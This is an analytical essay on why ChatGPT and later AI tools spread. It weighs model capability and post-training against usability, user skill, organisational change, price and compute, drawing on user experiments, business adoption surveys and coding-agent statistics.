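The better base model alone cannot explain why ChatGPT spread so quickly. Developers had access to GPT-3.5 for most of 2022, but the public took little interest. Training models to follow instructions was not enough either, because OpenAI had been selling such models since January 2021 without a similar boom.

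The dates are much less informative about reinforcement learning. ChatGPT appeared within days of text-davinci-003, so nobody had time to see whether the earlier model would have become popular on the API. Habryka's explanation fits the timing as well as Christiano's does.

Chat interfaces were not new when ChatGPT came out. Schulman recalled that Google had developed the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, which seemed more suited to playing characters than to practical work. Fedus told Heaven that he thought the odds were against ChatGPT because so many general-purpose chatbots had come before it. One commenter on Christiano's essay had been unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in conversation, but found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. This suggests that the training or the underlying model mattered as well as the website, although the commenter admitted that poor prompts might explain the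 earlier results.

Free access made it easy to try ChatGPT out of curiosity and probably sped up its growth. The much cheaper API model came in March 2023, too late to have started the boom. Christiano's point about unnoticed improvement also helps explain the speed. If models had been getting better for two years while most people had never used one directly, many could have found ChatGPT worth using as soon as they tried it.

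Models of GPT-3.5's ability seem to have needed greater usability to reach mass adoption. The same basic models had been available for almost a year before ChatGPT, and the playground probably would not have attracted 100 million users even if it had been free. A much stronger model might have spread despite being awkward to use.

ChatGPT's success cannot show that better usability was enough to make it spread, because its base model was also better than the 2020 GPT-3. OpenAI never released the original GPT-3 on a free chat website with the same conversational training. Even if it had, and GPT-3 had become just as popular, the cause might have been the website rather than the training.

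## What experiments show about users and better models

Researchers can separate the effect of the model from that of the website by randomly assigning people to different models behind the same interface. Such experiments measure how well people work with a tool they have been given, but not whether they would have chosen it, so they test the adoption claim only indirectly.

Few experiments separate the effects of post-training from those of the base model. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) came close. It compared how people did on five tasks, including crosswords, summaries and conversation, using the original GPT-3, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-001, a much smaller instruction-tuned model, and a model from another company, AI21 Labs. In some cases, the model that did worst by itself did as well as the others, or better, when a person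 worked with it.

### Benchmark scores and programmers' speed

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen et al., 2024) compared seven models by having 243 people, mostly computer science students, write code for 35 minutes. Better models helped, but not in proportion to their scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. The larger of two CodeLlama chat models scored 19% higher than the smaller one, and its users finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama model, but its users were only 8.3% faster. With about 30 people in each group, the true figure could be from 11% slower to 25% faster. GPT-4o's users, who were recruited later, were not significantly faster than GPT-3.5's.

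The researchers hid the task description from the models to imitate real work, where the goal is in the programmer's head. Programmers therefore had to explain what they wanted. They often complained that the assistant lacked context, and those using GPT-3.5 did not complain noticeably less.

Participants rated chat assistants as more helpful than autocomplete, which offers code suggestions as the programmer types, but they worked about equally fast with either. For CodeLlama, autocomplete used the base model and chat used an instruction-tuned version, so post-training and a chat window may have made the assistant more appealing without making participants faster. That could still increase adoption, because people choose tools partly by how helpful they seem.

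### What a year of model progress is worth

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind with professionals. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own fields, which took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 models through the same chat website. Merali paid $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7.

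Tasks took 8% less time for each year later the model was released. Merali then estimated how much of this reduction came from larger training runs. The figures below are changes in the logarithm of time, which are close to percentage changes when they are small.

Total: 0.0069 a month × 12 = 0.083

Compute: 0.0608 for each tenfold increase × log₁₀(6.1) = 0.048

Remainder: 0.083 − 0.048 = 0.035

Training compute grew by a factor of 6.1 each year. In the abstract, Merali attributes 56% of the gain to compute and 44% to "algorithmic progress", although this calculation gives 58% and 42%.

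Algorithmic progress is whatever remains after subtracting the effect of compute, so besides post-training it includes better model designs, better pre-training data and anything users learned. Some of the effect of post-training may be counted under compute instead, because developers now spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning. Post-training's share could therefore be higher or lower than the 44%.

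The split is also very uncertain. The estimate for compute is not statistically significant, and its margin of error ranges from roughly a 14% fall in task time each year to a 4% rise. The 8% trend also includes workers without AI, whom Merali treated as having a model from November 2022, while the estimate for compute covers only AI users. So part of the 8% may reflect the benefit of having any AI at all.

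Access to a model raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks but only $0.34 on tasks that required tools. The tool tasks included making a project timeline in a spreadsheet and emailing it, and finding figures in PDFs of more than 100 pages. The models could only exchange text with the user and had little access to tools, so people had to do most of the steps themselves. Merali acknowledges that this setup may understate what current models can do. The gap shows the limits of a plain chatbot, and an agent with access to the spreadsheet and the email account might have narrowed it.

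Task time also fell faster with newer models on analytical tasks (10.7% a year) than on tasks that required tools (4.8%). But when Merali adjusted for participants' backgrounds and experience with AI, both rates were about 10%. The experiment's evidence that chatbots help less with tool-based work is therefore stronger than its evidence that progress on such work is slower.

### When better models do not produce better work

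Merali also had the models do the analytical tasks alone. Their average grade rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. People working alone averaged 3.52. People working with a model averaged about 4.35 however strong the model was, so they improved on the weaker models' work but made the strongest models' work worse.

Merali concludes that users limit what they get from the best models. The participants had a financial reason to do better, because their average grade was below the 5 needed for the bonus. Many probably either did not recognise that the model's answer was better than their own version or left out part of the task when they described it.

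This result does not hold for every kind of work. In an earlier experiment, Merali (*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, 2024) gave 300 professional translators one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time for a short text by 12.3% and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. A translator can use the model's whole output as a draft and is well qualified to judge it, whereas a consultant who has to assemble a report from several answers has more chances to lose what the model got right.

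*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides evidence that people working with a model can do better than the model alone. The data come from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B alone got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and they did better than GPT-4o alone. Working with Llama raised it by 16 points, even though Llama alone did worse than people alone. The models' own scores differed by 32 points, but the gains they gave people differed by only 8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

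Most experiments look more like Merali's. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse, by 0.35 standard deviations, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a sharper pattern from older experiments, mostly with systems that sort cases into categories. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54.

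People often cannot know in advance whether they or the AI will do a task better, so these averages do not mean they can just leave the work to the better one. The averages do suggest why a stronger model might change how people work more than it improves their results with it. If a person's edits make the output worse, the person can gain more from the model by delegating the whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but the studies differed in too many other ways to show that dividing the task was the cause. Giving a model a whole part of a job also gives it more authority, which increases exposure.

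### How much of the gain comes from users

People may also need to change what they ask for before they benefit from a better model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) measured this with image generators, which turn a written description into a picture. In December 2023, 1,893 people each made at least ten attempts to reproduce a target image. The researchers randomly assigned them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting of prompts. Participants did not know which they had. Software scored how closely each picture matched the target, and the top fifth of participants earned a bonus.

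Let Q be the quality of the result, θ₁ and θ₂ the older and newer models, and x₁ and x₂ the prompts people write for each. The total gain from the upgrade is then:

ΔQ = [Q(θ₂, x₁) − Q(θ₁, x₁)] + [Q(θ₂, x₂) − Q(θ₂, x₁)]

The first bracket is the model effect, or what the new model adds if people keep using their old prompts. The second is the prompting effect, or what people add by writing prompts that suit the new model. To measure both, the researchers ran each group's prompts through the other group's model. The table shows the change in similarity to the target image, compared with DALL-E 2 users' prompts run on DALL-E 2.

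| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The model effect was 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain, and the prompting effect accounted for the other 49%. DALL-E 3's users wrote prompts that were 24% longer and more often built on their previous attempt. None of this required training in prompt writing. The total gain was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations, and the estimate of the prompting effect is imprecise.

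The even split also depends on the order of counting, as does the split of credit between pre-training and post-training. If the prompts change before the model does, prompts get 0.0020 of the 0.0164, or 12%, and the model gets 88%. The newer prompts made almost no difference on DALL-E 2, which could not use the extra detail. It is more accurate to say that each improvement depended on the other. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume the same in their model of a general-purpose technology and its users.

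Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple theory of how much effort people will make. In their formula, quality is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is now a number for the model's ability, s is the user's skill and x is effort. Each unit of effort costs k. The user does best by choosing:

x = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

As the model improves, this effort rises only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k and then falls, though the paper describes it as rising. Suppose s is 1 and k is 0.1. If θ doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, the best level of effort drops from 3.5 to 2.6. Quality rises from 0.75 to 0.875, but it would have reached 0.94 if the user had kept working as hard. A sensible user can therefore take part of the benefit of a better model as saved effort, which may also help explain why Merali's professionals worked faster with newer models without producing better work.

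### A convenience that reduced the benefit

In the third group, GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. OpenAI did this by default for developers, intending to improve the pictures. These participants still did better than those using DALL-E 2, but the rewriting erased 58% of the gain from using DALL-E 3, with an uncertainty range of 40% to 76%. GPT-4 often added unwanted details or slightly changed what the person had asked for. The participants could not see the new wording, so they could not correct it.

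Reproducing an exact image is a hard test for automatic rewriting. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" and wants an attractive picture may like the added detail. The rewriting is also done by software around the image model, so the result doesn't show that post-training itself reduced the benefit.

But post-training carries a similar risk, because it also builds in a developer's guess about what users want. A model trained to give full, polished answers may be easier for most people to use but more frustrating for someone who wants a short, literal answer. Features that save effort improve usability only if users still get the result they want.

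### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss in performance between a model working alone and people using it. Doctors wrote ten descriptions of everyday medical problems, and 1,298 adults in the UK each received one or two of them. Participants had to decide what care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

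Given the full description, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

People lost useful information at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Many people then left the right condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and users were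 barely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The 94.9% figure is a somewhat generous measure of what the models could do, because the doctors had already written down the relevant facts. A patient has to work out which facts are relevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap" and notes that doctors close it by asking questions. It cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made from a referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases.

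All three models had been post-trained for conversation, but that alone did not make them usable for this purpose. Better post-training might help if it taught models to ask about missing symptoms and to state the most urgent possibility clearly. Developers would need to test it with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on each case did not predict those of real people. A developer could therefore improve results with simulated patients without helping the public.

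The experiment took place between August and October 2024, and newer models may do better. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. An evaluation of ChatGPT Health, described in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, found that for more than half of the emergencies, it recommended care within 24 to 48 hours instead of sending the patient to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also became less urgent if friends or family had played down the symptoms.

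Users with some medical training can benefit much more than the public. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The students knew which findings mattered and could judge the model's suggestions. The trial also used different cases and scoring from those used with the public, so training may not explain the whole difference.

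### Skill with AI and the time it takes to learn

Being good at a subject and being good at using AI for it are partly separate skills. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to solve problems with and without a model, and found that at least 38% of the variation in ability with a model could not be predicted from ability without one. People who were better at working out what information the model had got better answers from it, but were no better at solving problems alone.

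Less able people often gain the most from AI. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, working with a model reduced the gap between stronger and weaker participants by about 59%. Among Merali's translators, a tenfold increase in compute saved the slower half 21.1% of their time and the faster half 4.9%. In the image experiment, weaker participants also gained more from the new model itself, but the benefit of adapting prompts did not vary measurably with skill.

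In these experiments, poor exchange of information between the person and the model often limited the results, and using a stronger model did not reliably fix this. This somewhat supports the view that usability matters more than raw capability for many users. It is weaker evidence for the importance of post-training in particular, because nearly all the models had already been post-trained and few researchers varied that stage alone. Developers could train models to provide some of what was missing, such as good follow-up questions, but knowing when to trust an answer depends partly on the user.

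Short sessions probably understate how much people can learn. The image task took a median of 22 minutes, and Merali's professionals had one practice attempt. That is enough time to try a more detailed prompt, but not to learn which jobs a model does reliably, build up tested instructions or reorganise a week's work around it. People who use coding agents for months have far more chance to do these things. At the end of the image session, DALL-E 3 users were still lengthening their prompts relative to those of DALL-E 2 users, so they had not finished adapting.

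But more practice will not necessarily bring better results. The advantage of DALL-E 3 users stayed roughly constant across their ten attempts, even though their prompts got longer. People can also learn to rely on a model too much or lose skills they no longer practise. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their combined results do not establish effects on learning or skill retention. Many of Merali's participants had used AI before, so some of their learning took place before the experiment.

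Slow learning also makes it harder to tell why adoption rises. If people need six months to learn to use a model well, the developer may release another before their work improves. Anyone comparing usage before and after the second release could then credit the new model's post-training for an increase that came from practice with the old one.

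## How fast firms have adopted AI and what holds them back

The people in those experiments already had an AI tool, but a firm must first decide to use one. Recent estimates of how many firms have done so differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

### What the adoption figures count

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment*.

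Until November 2025 the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services". The Bureau then broadened it to "any of its business functions", and the share rose to about 18%. A bakery that used a chatbot only to draft emails could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The new wording added more to the measured rate than two years of growth had, so the figures before and after the change do not form a single trend.

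Large firms report the most AI use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the Bureau's six latest surveys up to early October 2026. The adoption rate was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% among those with 100 to 249, and 27.9% among those with 50 to 99. It was between 21% and 24% in every smaller group. These were the last surveys to use the term "AI". Since 19 October, because of an executive order, the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI.

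Large firms are more likely than small ones to report using AI partly because they have more employees. If each employee had a 2% chance of using AI in a given fortnight, a firm of three would have a 6% chance of containing a user, and a firm of 300 would almost certainly contain one. Yet nearly 60% of large firms did not report any use, probably because the managers who fill in the survey don't know about much of their employees' use or don't count it as the firm's own.

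Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts a firm as an adopter in a given month if it paid for an AI product or service that month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares this measure with the Census figure and with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. The table adds Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives.

| Measure | Who is counted | What counts as adoption | Result |
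|---|---|---|---|
| Census, to 3 May 2026 | A representative sample of US businesses | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | More than 85,000 US businesses in Ramp's records | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% |
| Executive survey, November 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm currently uses AI | 69% |
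| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% |

The four figures differ mostly because they cover different firms. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, while most US businesses are very small. Ramp's customers are not typical firms either. Payment records miss free tools and AI features inside other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), but they include subscriptions that nobody uses. The Census figure is the best of the four for estimating the share of all US businesses that use AI, though it probably misses casual use.

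All four measures include light use. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. Employees in the US expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

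When the Census Bureau asked further questions between November 2025 and February 2026, 85% of firms using generative AI said they used it to write or edit documents and emails. Among all firms using AI, 64% said they had changed nothing about the business to do so, 15% had trained staff and 15% had built new ways of working. About 96% reported no effect on employment. This widespread but shallow use could be the early part of a productivity J-curve, but a J-curve requires firms to invest in reorganisation, and most of these firms said they were not doing so.

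### Do firms adopt in jumps?

Whether adoption jumps or climbs steadily is not a safe guide to whether better-trained models set its pace. If they do, adoption might be expected to jump when a much better one comes out, while a steady climb would fit more naturally with firms reorganising at their own speeds. But firms may need anywhere from a week to a year to approve the same new model, which would turn a single release into a gradual rise. Developers also release models so often that several small jumps could look like a smooth line.

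Ramp's records show a jump in the months after ChatGPT's launch and a steady rise since. The Census series began too late to capture that jump. Among the largest firms, the Census rate climbed from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, or roughly 1.3 percentage points a month. Willison's averages cover about twelve weeks, so they would smooth out a sudden rise. Single readings can exaggerate short-term changes. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo published a chart that appeared to show large firms' use falling from about 14% to 12%, shortly before the Census Bureau changed the question.

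Firms' choice of AI supplier changes faster than their decision to use AI at all. The St. Louis Fed reports that the share of businesses paying OpenAI levelled off late in 2025, while the share paying Anthropic grew much faster in early 2026 and overtook OpenAI's.

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied three model releases in early 2025 using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of models. Each new model gained users quickly, and its use levelled off within a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly displaced its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's cheap and fast Gemini 2.0 Flash was soon used more than any of its rivals, but use of those rivals did not fall, so it seems to have attracted new work. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew without an obvious drop in use of other models, but the first version was free and Google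 limited how much anyone could use it. Some of the apparently new work could have come from customers who had previously bought access to models outside OpenRouter, or from one large app joining OpenRouter in the same weeks.

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) followed OpenRouter over a longer period, from February 2024 to October 2026. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell to about 4% after a year. Rivals' newer models took about four-fifths of the lost share. But the whole market's revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, so a model still on sale a year later earned roughly as much as before and mostly just missed out on the growth.

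In translation, leading models did not lose share. One plausible reason is that they already translated well enough that customers had little reason to switch to a better model.

OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, by editing one line of text. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use ChatGPT directly. Together with the Census and Ramp figures, the releases suggest that better models quickly change where customers who have already built something on AI spend their money, but bring in new firms much more gradually. This partly supports the adoption claim among existing customers, though it does not isolate the effect of post-training.

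### The case that organisations must change first

Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because firms, laws and habits all have to adjust. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they extend the argument to AI that can improve itself. They argue that many of the limits on what AI can do in the world lie outside the AI system, so a more capable model would not remove them. For example, post-training can do little to settle who is responsible for a model's mistakes.

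The best evidence for this argument comes from studies of management. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (2026), a review of research on adoption, describes a 2012 study in which Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that American multinationals got more out of information technology than European firms did, largely because of how they managed people. In a more recent trial, researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an adviser based on GPT-4. The adviser made no difference on average, but revenue rose by over 15% for entrepreneurs who had already been doing well, while weaker performers did about 8% worse. Both groups got similar advice, but the weaker performers had asked about harder and vaguer problems.

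Employees don't always use the AI tools their firms give them. Eighteen months after their employers bought AI coding tools, only about half of the engineers in one large study had started using them. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, 82% of employees whose leaders supported AI used it regularly, compared with 41% of those without such support. Leaders may be more supportive where AI is more useful, so the difference probably overstates the effect of their support.

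European data are consistent with this, though one measure is ambiguous. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries between 2021 and 2025. Industries that had invested more in organisation and computer training adopted more AI. Adoption was lower where more firms reported what the researchers call "mismatch" obstacles, and this link strengthened over time. But "mismatch" covers missing data, missing expertise, incompatible systems and a belief that AI isn't useful to the firm. The last reason may reflect a weakness of the models. Firms may also notice a lack of skills only after they start using AI.

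New firms offer a good test of whether organisational change holds back adoption, because they have no old procedures to replace. If they used AI no more than established firms in the same industry, organisational change would look much less important. Yotzov and colleagues did find more use at younger firms, although young firms differ in other ways, including the age of their directors. The fact that 64% of adopters changed nothing is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because it means that firms can start using AI without reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that firms must reorganise to get much from AI, and that they would therefore expect the absence of effects on employment and productivity. That reply would be wrong if firms that changed nothing began to report large gains soon after a new model came out.

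### The case that models lack necessary abilities

Firms may be slow to adopt AI because models cannot yet do most of the work. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) thought it was hard to get humanlike work out of the models, after he had spent more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to help produce his podcast. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any desk job.) He denied that large companies were holding back because of stodgy managers.

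Patel put the argument more sharply in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*: "economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities". Firms hire skilled strangers all the time, and those people soon become useful. He argued that a model as able as a person should be easier to take on, because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself, with less risk than hiring someone new. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If models could replace them, Patel argued, firms would be spending trillions on AI, and AI companies' revenue was far below that.

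Patel thought AI models lacked the ability to learn on the job. He described a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel answered that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small judgements, so nobody would pay to train a model for each one. People are valuable because they learn to make these judgements from experience and a colleague's comments.

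This argument also applies to post-training, which developers currently use to teach models skills in advance, such as operating a web browser or building a financial model in a spreadsheet. If most jobs depend on knowledge that exists only inside one firm, more training of this kind will enable models to do common tasks one after another, but not the rest of each job. The ability to learn on the job would count as raw capability, since even skilled users could not get existing models to do it.

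The comparison with hiring shows convincingly that the models of 2025 were not equivalent to employees, but it explains less well why many firms didn't use tools that already saved other firms time. A new employee also steps into a job that the firm has already designed, with a manager, a contract and someone to take responsibility. The two explanations overlap, since firms must reorganise around a model partly because it can't learn how they work by itself. A model that could would need much less reorganisation.

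Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel, 2026). He was impressed by how quickly AI had gone from struggling with school math competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI research has similarly clear measures of success, and AI already speeds it up. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

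Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still maintained that firms currently get so little from AI because models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. As an example, he said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

In mathematics, developers made rapid progress with automatic checks, without waiting for industries to reorganise. Where such checks are possible, capability can evidently advance far ahead of use. This qualifies Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which *Lab vs. Life* summarises as the claim that AI improves through feedback between research and practical use. On that view, slow adoption could hold back capability too.

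A model that learned on the job and cost less than an employee would allow a direct test of Patel's explanation. If firms that hire readily still took years to adopt it, missing abilities could not have been the main obstacle. A weaker test, possible now, is to compare two teams that have the same model and do similar work. If only one team uses it, the model's abilities cannot explain the difference.

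### Unused abilities or a weak product?

OpenAI holds almost the opposite view, that models can already do far more than people use them for. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. The sevenfold difference mentioned earlier comes from this count. It compares power users, at the 95th percentile of Plus subscribers, with typical users, at the median. Power users also used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, so they were setting harder tasks as well as sending more messages. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

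OpenAI found a threefold gap between leading and lagging countries. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use, ahead of many richer countries. As OpenAI acknowledges, a $20 monthly subscription takes a larger share of income in poorer countries, so subscribers there may be unusually keen users.

Some people never try the AI tools they have, which is a better sign of an overhang than uneven use. Among active users of ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used advanced features reported saving more time, though some of them may have had jobs that suited those features.

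Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, thinks the problem lies with the product. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), he describes talk of a "capability gap" as a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks clear product-market fit, meaning that it does not meet a strong, regular need for most users. Only about 5% of users paid. According to figures OpenAI published, 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans argues that people who cannot think of a use for a chatbot this week may not think of one when the model improves. They may not know what to type into a blank screen, or a chat window may be the wrong tool for what they need.

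Evans's figures don't establish his claim that these users open ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, since 1,000 messages could be spread over most days of the year. The figures presumably also include people who joined late in 2025 and had only weeks to send messages. Even so, they suggest that most users don't depend on ChatGPT.

If Evans is right, usability depends heavily on products designed around particular jobs, which post-training does not supply. These products are complementary innovations, and he doubts that OpenAI will invent most of them.

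Microsoft's rollout of its Copilot assistant to part of its own workforce gives some support to both sides. According to *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, use rose at first, then fell sharply because employees had no protected time to learn and experiment. Use recovered after Microsoft changed how it managed the rollout. The fall looks like Evans's account of people who tried a chatbot and found little to do with it. The recovery suggests that the assistant had been more useful than employees realised, though managers can also push employees to use a tool that does little for them.

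OpenAI's explanation would look wrong if light users got training and time to practise but went back to their old habits once the novelty had passed. Evans would look wrong if a better model alone, in the same chat window, turned light users into heavy daily users.

### Price, computing supply and regulation

Falling prices have not removed the obstacles to adoption, and their effect is hard to study. Fradkin points out that the best test of whether price matters is to change one model's price and see how its use responds, but developers seldom do this. Zhang and colleagues found that developers changed the posted prices of closed models in fewer than 5% of monthly observations. The price of a given level of quality still fell by about 70% a year, because new models offered more for the money. A firm that has tested and approved one model therefore gets none of this saving until it does the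 work of moving to another.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall, meaning that when prices fall, use rises by a smaller percentage. Customers paid high prices for models they trusted with important work. But comparing different models can hide the effect of price, since expensive models are usually better. The study also reports that total use of some efficient models rose sharply as they became cheaper, because people ran them for longer and more often.

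OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna offers a test of whether price was holding back use. Use would have to rise fivefold for customers' spending to stay the same. If it rose no faster than use of similar models whose prices didn't change, price had not been holding those customers back.

For people in poor countries, price is a more obvious limit. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* quotes a calculation that ChatGPT Pro, an expensive plan, would cost 38.6 months of income in low-income countries. Free versions reduce this barrier, but they offer less.

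Computing power could limit use even when customers are willing to pay. Dylan Patel, who founded the research company SemiAnalysis and is no relation, told Patel in 2026 that about a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. If developers cannot serve everyone, a better-trained model may lead to higher prices or tighter usage limits instead of wider adoption. If this explanation is right, new data centres should bring a surge in use without any change to the models, and the extra capacity should not sit idle. Scarcity most plausibly limits heavy users, and is unlikely to explain why executives use AI for only an hour and a half a week.

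Regulation appears to have a small effect. Cette and colleagues found that industries more exposed to a type of rule fell further behind in countries where that rule was stricter. This held for restrictions on competition among suppliers of services such as energy and communications, regulation of digital markets, and rules on hiring and firing. The result for hiring and firing rules partly supports the organisational explanation, since strict rules make it harder for a firm to rearrange jobs around AI. Legal and privacy worries, like costs, became less closely linked to low adoption between 2021 and 2025.

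The ranking of US industries by AI adoption is also evidence against regulation as the main limit. In Ramp's records, finance and insurance rank second, behind the information sector, even though banks and insurers are among the most closely regulated businesses in the country. Construction and restaurants, where most work happens away from a desk, rank last.

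## Coding agents and the work people delegate to them

In Ramp's records, businesses in the information sector, which includes software companies, are the most likely to pay for AI. This is roughly what to expect if post-training sets the pace of adoption. AI should then spread fastest where post-training works best, and reinforcement learning works especially well on code because a computer can run the code and check the result.

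### How quickly coding agents spread

Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a command-line tool in February 2025. OpenAI's Codex followed shortly after. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) dates Claude Code's web version to October 2025 and both companies' desktop apps to 2026.

Agents often leave traces in the projects they work on, such as an instruction file or a note naming the agent as co-author of a change. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched for these traces in 128,018 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They had made an earlier estimate in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). In April they repeated the search and added about 12,800 projects created since late August 2025 (*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*,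 2026).

Another measure is the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that began with an agent's draft. The figures come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). The table also includes weekly users of Codex, from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) and two Chinese news reports, 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* and 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026).

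| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub projects with traces of a coding agent | Mid-October 2025 | 15–19% |
| | February 2026 | 22–29% |
| | April 2026, older projects | 26–33% |
| | April 2026, projects created since late August 2025 | 72–76% |
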